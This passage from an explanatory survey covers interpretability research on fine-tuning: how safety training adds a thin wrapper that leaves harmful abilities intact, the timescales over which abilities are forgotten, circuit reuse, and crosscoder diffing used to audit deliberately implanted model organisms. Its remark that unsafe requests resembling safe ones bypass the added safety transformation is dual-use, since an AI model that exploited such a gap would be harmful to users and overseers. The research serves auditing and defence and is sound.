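After safety fine-tuning, the networks' activity for safe and unsafe inputs formed two separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. Stronger training methods moved the clusters further apart. The unsafe cluster stretched along one dominant direction, while the safe one roughly kept its shape. Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models showed a similar separation on 500 safe and unsafe instructions.

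To find the cause, Jain and colleagues examined the first weight matrix of the MLP in the last two layers. If W is the matrix before safety fine-tuning and ΔW is the change, then for an input a the new output is

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

For safe inputs, ΔWa was close to zero, so the layer worked almost as before. For unsafe inputs, it was much larger and pointed mostly in directions that W hardly ever produces. Suppose W only produces outputs of the form (x, y, 0). A safe input might still give (2, 1, 0), while an unsafe one gives (2, 1, 3). Later layers can use the third number to tell the two apart.

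The researchers describe this as moving unsafe inputs into the null space of the weights, which normally means the input directions that a matrix ignores. They actually measured the left null space, the output directions that a matrix cannot produce. An MLP's first matrix has more outputs than inputs, so it cannot produce most output directions, and even a random ΔW would point largely outside its range. The comparison with ordinary instruction fine-tuning, where ΔW stayed closer to the directions that W already produced, is therefore more informative than the raw measurement.

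An intervention supports the idea that ΔW is specific to unsafe inputs. When the researchers extended the change in the same direction, the networks refused unsafe instructions more reliably and still followed safe ones about as well. The networks' top logits also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs, as expected if nearly all unsafe inputs should get the same answer.

This kind of safety fine-tuning leaves the harmful ability in place, so it can only help if the network's activity marks a request as unsafe. If an unsafe request produces activity similar to a safe one's, the network applies little of the added transformation and processes the request with the abilities it had before fine-tuning.

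### Fast suppression and slow drift

Most of this evidence comes from models fine-tuned for a limited time. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) continued fine-tuning for up to 10 million steps, long after the models' behavior had changed.

Their main model was a transformer with 12.6 million parameters, trained on sequences from a four-level grammar. One symbol at the top expands into two, each of these into two more, and so on until there are 16 tokens. Every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. The researchers then fine-tuned the model only on sequences built from three of the six, without directly penalizing the other three.

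The share of deleted expansions in the model's output soon fell from one half to almost zero. To see whether the model still understood them, Luo and colleagues replaced an expansion in the context with a deleted synonym and compared the model's internal activity. The activity remained nearly identical for a long time. The model could also still use a context full of deleted expansions to predict the next token, which is better evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the model still used the information. Both abilities broke down only after orders of magnitude more training.

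The researchers attribute the two timescales to two kinds of movement in the weights. Adam, the optimizer they used, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the steps are random, they partly cancel, and the distance is only about η√t. The time needed to move a distance d is therefore

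t ≈ d/η for a consistent push

t ≈ (d/η)² for random steps

With a learning rate of η = 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes about 100 steps in the same direction or 10,000 in random directions. With a learning rate ten times lower, it takes about 1,000 or 1 million.

Measurements at three learning rates (η) fit this pattern. The time until the model stopped producing deleted expansions varied as 1/η, and the time until its representations decayed varied as 1/η². The researchers then changed the loss so that it no longer lowered the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations still decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

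Keeping the weights near their pre-trained values delayed or prevented the loss of the representations, without slowing the initial suppression. Sufficiently strong weight decay made the representations disappear sooner. As in the cleanup phase of grokking, it removed what was no longer needed to fit the training data.

Luo and colleagues found a similar sequence in a model with about 34 million parameters, which they trained on documents that mixed English and French sentences and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100 of fine-tuning, the model stopped writing French. Its activity for normal French sentences became hard to distinguish from its activity for French sentences with shuffled words only after about step 100. Before this change, a little bilingual training restored the model's French immediately, and afterward relearning was much slower. The pattern was the same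 for English and Turkish. Fine-tuning can therefore erase an ability soon after hiding it, at least in a small model.

This account can reconcile most of the earlier findings. A model between the two timescales has changed its behavior but kept the abilities behind it. The DPO run of Lee and colleagues was short and barely moved the weights, so it probably falls in this range. Longer training or larger steps can take a model past this range, which fits the loss of abilities that Jain, Kirk and colleagues saw at high learning rates. The exact 1/η² rule may not apply to their compiled networks, because it depends on how Adam scales its steps.

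The study also shows that slow relearning does not prove an ability was erased, though fast relearning is good evidence that it was only hidden. In the grammar model, deleted expansions began to take longer to relearn while the representations were still intact, because longer fine-tuning had made those expansions less and less likely.

Luo and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, mostly on a narrower version of the original data. New material can disrupt a model more. When they replaced the rules at one level of the grammar, the model at first reverted to predicting from the levels below, then slowly relearned the rest. They saw the two timescales only "in limited cases" when they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on particular code-formatting styles. They leave open what happens under reinforcement learning, which may draw out existing abilities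 more than it suppresses them.

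## Fine-tuning for a task: old circuits or new ones?

When fine-tuning makes a model better at a task, it may have improved a circuit the base model already had or built a new one. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, concluded that an old circuit had improved. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, found so many changed connections that they describe the result as a new circuit. The two teams studied different tasks and counted different things.

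### Finding an object in a list of boxes

Prakash and colleagues told language models which object was in each of seven boxes, then asked what one of the boxes held. A shorter prompt with three boxes might be "The key is in Box M, the lamp is in Box T, the coin is in Box R. Box T contains the", where the right next word is "lamp". Naming one of the seven objects at random gives 14 percent accuracy.

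They compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was trained on user conversations, Goat-7B on arithmetic problems with LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same problems with all its weights trainable. None of this training was about boxes, but the arithmetic models got 82 percent of the box questions right, compared with 66 percent for Llama-7B.

To find the circuit in Llama-7B, the researchers used path patching, which tests one connection at a time. For each prompt, they also ran a version with different objects, labels and question. They copied activity from that run along a single connection in the original run and computed

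(p_patched − p_original) / p_original

where p is the probability of the right answer. A score of −0.5 means that the probability halved. They started with the attention heads that directly affect the output and worked backward to the heads that feed them. After dropping heads that contributed less than 1 percent, they had 72 heads in four groups. In the lamp example, the groups work as follows:

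1. Five structure readers, at the first mention of "T", collect information about that part of the list.
2. Twenty position detectors, at the "T" in the question, use this information to detect where in the list the right object is.
3. Seven position transmitters carry the position to the last word of the prompt.
4. Forty value fetchers, also at the last word, use the position to attend to "lamp" and copy it to the output.

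The researchers tested what the heads carry by copying their outputs from one prompt to another. Suppose prompt A asks about its third box, and prompt B, which has different objects and labels, asks about its first. After head outputs are copied from A into B, the model should name A's third object if those heads carry an object, or B's third object if they carry a position. The value fetchers carried the object, and most of the detectors and transmitters carried the position. The test did not show what the structure readers carry, so the researchers named those heads for where they attend.

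They then kept these 72 heads in each model, replaced every other head's output with its average, and left the MLPs in place. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's accuracy.

| Model | Whole model | Llama-7B's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

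Random sets with as many heads as the circuit got at most 1 percent right. In Goat-7B, the circuit from Llama-7B did better on its own than the whole of Llama-7B. Since the heads are the same, this part of the gain must come from changes in what the heads or the MLPs compute.

The 72-head circuit from Llama-7B still scores 9 points below the whole Goat-7B. The researchers also searched Goat-7B separately and found a circuit of 175 heads, which includes 54 of the original 72 in the same groups. This circuit is larger partly because they started from 200 candidate heads in Goat-7B and only 90 in Llama-7B.

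The larger circuit also worked in Llama-7B. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages, accuracy rose from 66 to 77 percent without any fine-tuning. They suspect that some of those heads interfere with the right answer. The same change did not improve accuracy in Goat-7B, so fine-tuning may have helped partly by reducing this interference.

### Copying activity between models

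To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and replaced the outputs of selected heads in Llama-7B with those of the same heads in the fine-tuned model. This can improve Llama-7B's performance only if the two models encode information in compatible ways.

Copying the value fetchers' outputs was enough to raise Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models. Copying the position transmitters' outputs gave a smaller but substantial gain. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models carry better position information and use it better to fetch the object.

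The evidence from the position transmitters is more informative than that from the value fetchers. The value fetchers come last, so their outputs already reflect any earlier improvement, and copying them is close to copying the answer. The position transmitters act before the model has fetched the object, so a gain from copying their outputs shows that the position information itself improved.

Later work points out other limits of the method. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), the method locates where information takes effect during a run, but finding where that information comes from requires patching weights. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) calls the patched model a chimera because it combines the base model's weights with a specialist's activity. Training a small set of weights might not reproduce that activity.

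Patching can also recover a gain from fine-tuning without explaining it. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's activity into its base model, along a small set of directions in which the two models' activity differed, raised accuracy from 36.3 to 73.0 percent. Copying the fine-tuned model's Fourier features raised it only to 37.3 percent, so most of the gain did not come from those features.

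Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improves an existing mechanism and does not fundamentally change it. This fits with the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found, which also left old abilities in place. But Prakash and colleagues tested only the box task, which Llama-7B could already do far better than chance, so their result is weak evidence about tasks that a base model mostly fails.

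### When the base model starts out poor at the task

Wang and colleagues therefore chose math problems on which the base models did badly. They mainly studied Pythia-1.4B and repeated some tests on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. They described each circuit by its nodes (attention heads and MLPs) and its edges (connections that carry one node's output into a later node).

Patching every edge separately would take a run for each one. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

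1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as 12 + 7, and on a corrupted one, such as 12 − 7, and record what each edge carries.
2. Work backward from the loss to find its gradient at each edge, meaning how fast the loss changes as the edge's activity changes.
3. Multiply the difference between the two recorded activities by the gradient.
4. Keep the edges with the largest results, ignoring their sign.

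If an edge carries 0.5 on the clean prompt and 0.2 on the corrupted one, and the loss falls by 4 for each unit of activity, the edge's score is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The estimate assumes that the loss changes along a straight line, so it can miss an important edge if the gradient happens to be near zero. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the gradient over five points between the clean and corrupted activity:

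score = | (e_corrupted − e_clean) · average gradient |

The researchers built circuits from the top 5 percent of edges, before fine-tuning and at ten points during it. Even in the base model, the circuits had a faithfulness above 70 percent. Faithfulness measures how well a circuit matches the model's outputs, whether right or wrong, so the base model's circuit may not solve the problems correctly. Faithfulness scores can also depend heavily on how researchers compute them.

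Most nodes stayed in the circuit throughout fine-tuning, but edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes, relative to their initial numbers. The edge changes were concentrated in the middle layers and became rarer as accuracy improved. The pattern was similar with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Edges change more than nodes partly because of how each is counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as it keeps at least one selected edge. If an attention head loses nine of its ten edges and gains nine others, that counts as 18 edge changes and no node change. The finding still shows that a circuit's edges can change a lot while its list of heads stays stable, but a higher rate of edge change alone does not show that the model has learned a new algorithm.

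### Using the changed edges to guide training

Wang and colleagues used their finding to design CircuitLoRA, a variant of LoRA. It gives a rank of 32 to the five layers with the most edge change and a rank of 8 to the others. The table compares CircuitLoRA's accuracy with that of ordinary LoRA at rank 16, which trains slightly more parameters, and with that of a control that gives the extra rank to five random layers.

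| Task | Base model | LoRA | CircuitLoRA | Random layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 78.4% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Continuing number sequences | 15.7% | 83.4% | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| Evaluating linear functions | 32.0% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 97.7% |

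Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.46 percent over LoRA with a similar number of parameters. The random control suggests that the choice of layers matters. But the largest gain is on number sequences, where the researchers also doubled the learning rate in the selected layers, so the extra rank may not explain all of that gain.

A practical drawback of the method is that one must already have fine-tuned the model to know which edges will change. For two-step problems, such as (61 − 45) × 45, the researchers partly avoided this by combining the circuits for the separate steps. This gave 65.5 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent with the full task's circuit and 62.3 percent with random layers.

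Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, propose a more general solution. They argue that for a new task, the neurons that seem important before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that matter afterward. They first fine-tune briefly on 1 percent of the data, at 1 percent of the usual learning rate, to find the direction in which the weights start to move. They then estimate how each neuron's attribution score would change if the weights kept moving that way. The estimate assumes the early direction predicts the rest of training well.

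### From left-to-right text to masked diffusion

Developers can convert an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model by training it further, and this larger change in training gives another test of when old circuits survive. An autoregressive model writes text from left to right, one token at a time. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over one or more steps, using the text on both sides.

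*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two such pairs, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B. Two of its four tasks depend mostly on earlier text. One is to name the person who receives an object in a short story, and the other is to give a year later than one already mentioned. The other two tasks require the whole answer to fit together. One of these, Countdown, is to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 12 from 3, 5 and 9 with 3 × (9 − 5). The other is to fill in a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

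For each model and task, the researchers selected the 1,000 edges with the highest attribution scores. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. They also computed each circuit's average layer, weighted by attribution.

| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Average layer | Overlap, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
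| Name the recipient | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Give a later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill in a phrase | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means that the two models share about 324 of their 1,000 edges, and an overlap of 0.008 means that they share about 16. Removing the shared edges reduced accuracy at naming the recipient to 28.1 percent, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at 92.4 percent.

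Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves old circuits where they suit the task and reorganizes them where the task needs the whole text. The circuits for Countdown and phrase filling moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier, which supports this conclusion. The overlaps between circuits support it less consistently. Between Qwen and Dream, the circuits overlap more for phrase filling than for naming the recipient, and LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA share few edges on any task.

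Conversion changes the training objective, the data and how the model processes text at once, so the comparison cannot show which change moved the circuits. The circuits may have shifted to earlier layers because even the first layer of a diffusion model can use text that comes later in the sequence.

The researchers analyzed only problems that both models in a pair solved. Dream solved 47.7 percent of the Countdown problems and Qwen 23.6 percent, so the analysis leaves out the problems that only Dream solved. Dream used almost entirely different edges even on the analyzed problems, which Qwen could already solve.

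### The layers that change most and the layers that matter most

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the largest internal changes from fine-tuning produce the improvement in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. If they did, researchers could find the important parts of a fine-tuned model by looking for what changed most. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets each, two for judging sentiment, two for answering questions about a text and two for translating English into French.

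They measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed and how much attribution its edges had in the fine-tuned model, counting only the 400 highest-scoring edges. The layers with the largest changes in attention were mostly not the ones with the highest attribution. Attribution was also concentrated in fewer layers than the changes in attention were.

The researchers checked the attribution scores by patching in activity from corrupted prompts. Patching the 400 top-scoring edges lowered performance by 79 to 86 percent, compared with 44 to 67 percent for 400 random edges. The scores therefore reflect importance, though even random edges mattered a good deal.

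A mismatch between how much a head changes and how much it matters is not surprising. A head can move its attention from one irrelevant word to another, changing a lot without affecting the answer. A head that already worked well in the base model can be essential without changing at all. Attribution in the fine-tuned model shows which components the model now relies on, but not which changes made it better than the base model. Cross-model patching tests the latter more directly.

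How much a model appears to change also depends on the measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the activations of Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.96 in every layer and task examined. But when the same activations were encoded with a sparse autoencoder, the resulting latents diverged steeply. Some of this divergence may arise because an autoencoder trained on the base model fits the fine-tuned model less well.

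Studies also differ on where the main changes occur. Li and colleagues found the largest changes in activity in roughly the last tenth of the layers, while Wang and colleagues found edge changes mostly in the middle layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, also places the integration of new information in the middle layers. These findings are compatible because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a change made in the middle can carry through to the end and combine with changes from later layers.

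Fine-tuning a model on one task can harm its performance on others that use the same components. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one kind of task, its performance on other kinds usually fell, and it fell more when the tasks shared more edges. Freezing the shared components during training reduced the damage in all nine combinations of model and tasks they tried. Freezing any large part of a model limits how much it can change, so a comparison with freezing random sets of components of the same size would strengthen this result.

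### New facts that old circuits cannot use

Fine-tuning can also add information that the model's existing circuits fail to use. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught new biomedical and academic facts to six Qwen and LLaMA models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For example, a model learned that the embryo expresses the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The model then had to name the drug that targets a protein expressed in the embryo.

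After fine-tuning on 1,000 facts, the models recalled at least 97 percent of them but correctly answered only 5 to 18 percent of such two-step questions. They answered 77 to 98 percent correctly when asked which entity two facts had in common, an answer they had already learned to give for each fact separately.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the models held the facts in the wrong layers by copying the activity at the first entity (such as "embryo") from one layer to another within the same model, on the same question. They tried all pairs of layers and counted a question as solved if any pair gave the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on the biomedical questions rose from 11.4 to 54.2 percent. The most effective copies went from early or late layers into middle ones.

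The researchers conclude that the model has stored the fact where its reasoning circuit can't use it. The small transformer that grokked two-step facts had a similar problem, because its upper layers had no copy of the isolated facts.

The 54.2 percent figure is an upper limit, because choosing the best pair of layers requires knowing the answer. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and so 1,296 pairs, which gives many chances for a pair to succeed by luck. As a control, the researchers copied in activity from unrelated questions and reached 18.4 percent. But they copied it only into the layer it came from, so the control had only 36 chances per question.

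A change to training provides better evidence because it does not use the answers to the two-step questions. Dai and colleagues added a term that pulls the entity's activity in a middle layer toward its activity in a later layer:

loss = answer loss + λ × ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

The later activity serves as a fixed target. With λ = 1, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 9.6 to 18.7 percent in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2 to 15.7 percent in LLaMA-3.2-3B, while the models still recalled about 98 percent of the facts. Applying the same term to the words just before the entity did not help. The location of a fact therefore affects whether the model can use it, but both models still failed to solve more than 80 percent of the two-step questions.

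### What the answer depends on

An old circuit is more likely to survive fine-tuning if the base model already had some ability at the task, but this is not guaranteed. Dream's circuit edges for Countdown differ almost completely from Qwen's on problems that both could solve. Survival also depends on how different the new task is from the old one. Llama-7B read and wrote text the same way after arithmetic training as before, whereas conversion to diffusion changed how Qwen does both. A model with low accuracy may still have the necessary parts, since the models that Dai and colleagues studied often had the facts but failed to combine them.

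The findings of Prakash and colleagues differ from those of Wang and colleagues partly because the two groups measured circuits differently. Prakash and colleagues mainly compared which heads belong to the circuit and what they carry. Wang and colleagues also found that most nodes persist. The heads that track boxes could have changed many of their connections without leaving the circuit. A direct comparison would use one method to follow both heads and edges, on tasks the same base model does well and tasks it does badly. It would also need cross-model patching to show which changes produce the gain.

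## Comparing a chat model with its base model

Prakash and colleagues could copy activity between models and measure the effect because they had chosen a task with known right answers. Chat training changes how a model responds to almost any prompt, so it is hard to know in advance what to test. Model diffing means looking for the differences between two models without picking a task first. One of its main tools is the crosscoder, which describes both models with a single set of latents, so a latent that only one model uses should be easy to identify.

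### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder. To compare two models, researchers run both on the same text, record their activity at one layer, and train the crosscoder to reconstruct both recordings. For each token, it works as follows:

1. An encoder takes the base model's activity h_base and the chat model's activity h_chat and produces one shared list of activations, with a number f for each latent. Most of these numbers are zero.
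2. Every latent has two directions, d_base and d_chat. The base decoder multiplies each d_base by that latent's f and adds up the results to approximate h_base. The chat decoder does the same with d_chat to approximate h_chat.

Training minimizes

(squared error for h_base) + (squared error for h_chat) + μ × the sum over latents of f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of a direction. The last term is an L1 penalty of strength μ. It keeps most latents inactive and shortens any direction that does little to reduce the error. A latent that helps to reconstruct only the chat model should therefore end up with a d_base of almost zero length.

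Researchers use this to sort the latents. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compute

relative norm difference = ½ × [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / (the larger of the two norms)]

The result is 0.5 if d_chat and d_base have equal norms, and 0.95 if d_chat has norm 1 and d_base has norm 0.1. Latents above 0.9 count as chat-only, those below 0.1 as base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

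Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each, with four to five thousand latents in each model-specific group. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, which fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning leaves most of a model intact. The researchers were looking for the model-specific latents, but could not readily interpret most of them.

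In the comparisons reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. Their explanation is that a shared latent reduces the error for two models at once, so when the dictionary is too small for every concept, a model-specific latent has to cover several concepts to be worth including. The researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts and penalized those latents less, which made the model-specific latents easier to interpret. They also found nearly equal numbers of specific latents for the two models, often on similar topics, and could not fully explain why.

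### Shared concepts that look chat-only

Minder and colleagues asked whether chat-only latents are really specific to the chat model. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 100 million tokens each of web text and conversations. A crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents. The researchers found two ways the penalty can make a concept look chat-only when both models have it.

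They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and μ is 0.4. For a single latent, the crosscoder minimizes the loss by reconstructing each strength minus μ/2, or zero if that is negative. It then reconstructs 0.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so a concept that is only weaker in the base model appears to be missing from it.

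The second is latent decoupling. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models, with directions of length 1. When its activation is 1, a single shared latent adds a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent together add the same penalty and reconstruct both models equally well, so the loss is no lower with the shared latent. In the trained crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent that pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts, which suggests that the models encode the same concept but use it in different contexts. The other pairs overlapped more, as expected under decoupling.

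To detect both artifacts, the researchers developed a test called latent scaling. For each chat-only latent, they find the number β that minimizes

the sum over tokens of ‖β × f × d_chat − h_base‖²

To test whether a latent's concept is specific to the chat model, researchers measure how much of the latent's chat direction is present in the base model when the latent is active. They then divide this by the same measurement for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

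The researchers then repeat the calculation separately on the part of each model's activity that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it fails to reconstruct. With shrinkage, the concept remains in the unreconstructed part of the base model's activity, while with decoupling it is in the reconstructed part, because other latents have supplied it.

Changing the sparsity rule reduces both problems. A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on norms and keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, here an average of 100 per token, setting the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. The limit on activations also discourages splitting a shared concept into two latents, because that uses two of the kept activations instead of one.

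Minder and colleagues compared the two kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as false if its latent-scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: latents specific to the tuned model | False | BatchTopK: latents specific to the tuned model | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
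| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

In the last two rows, the BatchTopK crosscoder avoids false results only because no latent passes the cutoff for relative norms. The medical comparison contained 13 latents with ratios below 0.2, but none passed the norm cutoff. BatchTopK is also biased toward shared latents. It selects a latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model before one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. Choosing the strongest latents separately for each model removed this bias and produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling, and no more latents passed latent scaling.

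The L1 results appeared in more than one training run. Minder and colleagues also saw both artifacts in the crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which other researchers had trained on the same two Gemma models.

### What chat training added

The chat-only latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder mostly have clear meanings. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation was 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Another responds when the user states something false. Several concern refusal, each with its own triggers. One of these was strongly active when a user expressed dislike of French people but inactive when a user asked how to build a bomb, which other refusal latents respond to. Other latents concern the length of answer the user wants, missing information, and requests to summarize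 or rephrase.

About 40 percent of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models to test whether such latents affect behavior. They ran the base model up to layer 13, added the chat directions of selected latents to its activity, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the hybrid's next-token probabilities were from the real chat model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. With no latents added, the divergence was more than three times as large near the start of an answer as over the whole answer.

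Adding all the latents closed 59 percent of the gap between the two models over full answers and 78 percent over tokens 2 to 10. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so both capture the difference, but they divide it among their latents differently.

The researchers then took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference and compared the top half with the bottom half. Near the start of an answer, the top half closed 50 percent of the gap and the bottom half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half by relative norm difference did no better than the bottom half, but ranking the same latents by latent scaling separated the useful ones. This is good evidence for latent scaling, because the hybrid test does not depend on it. The test doesn't show how much of the gap the 134 chat-only latents would close by themselves, since the top half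 contains 1,588 latents.

Two further results show limits to what the dictionary explains. Over full answers, the chat model activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents together. Copying the chat model's activity at the template tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. The hybrid uses the chat model's upper layers, so the test covers only the differences that arise by layer 13.

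Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot show whether chat training created a concept or led the model to use an existing one in new situations. A latent for false statements by the user, for example, may reflect something the base model could already detect in other kinds of text.

### Narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces

Researchers often test diffing methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have a known, unusual property. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum et al., 2025) showed that researchers can identify the training topic of many such models without a dictionary, or even any text about the topic.

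The study covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful advice, and six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word. The last had been trained on number sequences written by another model, which made it prefer cats.

The method, called the Activation Difference Lens, has three steps:

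1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, and average the difference in their middle-layer activity at each of the first five tokens.
2. Translate these average differences into words, with the logit lens and with a related method that inserts the difference into a short prompt and records which token the model predicts next.
3. Add a difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answers unrelated questions.

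For a model trained on risky financial advice, the second step gave words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". In the third step, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced a pitch for high-growth stocks. Depending on the model, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 words at the best position were relevant to the training topic.

To avoid relying on their own interpretation, the researchers had a GPT-5 agent use these results to work out what each model had been trained on. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally required identifying the broad topic, and a 4 or 5 required specific details.

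| Agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the traces, 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| With the traces, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Without the traces, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The traces usually revealed the topic but much less often the details.

The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a constant push toward baking lowers the loss on all of them. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along the difference direction with the base model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested. On ordinary text it fell in two of them, as expected if the push had been harmful there. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even at one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples. With equal amounts of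 each, no agent's average score was above 2. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the Llama model.

Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. When the researchers compared a base model with a chat model that had then been trained on a false fact, the agent identified the fact about as well as before, despite the much larger change from chat training. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for realistic ones, and recommend mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the training data. Diffing methods can detect changes in these models more easily than an unknown change in a commercial chat model.

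### A crosscoder for small changes

Narrow fine-tuning is easy to detect with average differences, but ordinary crosscoders often miss it. The changes are small and contribute little to the reconstruction error, so shared concepts take most of the places in the dictionary. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to give these differences more weight. They reserved 20 percent of the latents for shared concepts and added a term to the loss:

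‖(h_tuned − h_base) − the sum over non-shared latents of f × (d_tuned − d_base)‖²

The non-shared latents thus have to reconstruct the difference between the models as well as the activity itself. To make differences more common in the training data, the researchers included each model's answers to general prompts and ran both models on all of these answers.

They tested this on ten model organisms of the same four kinds. For each, they took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms. They checked whether steering with these latents changed the relevant behavior and whether the texts that activated them most were about the right topic. By this standard, Delta-Crosscoder recovered a relevant latent in all ten organisms. The version Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed, with designated shared latents, succeeded in six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in about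 half or fewer.

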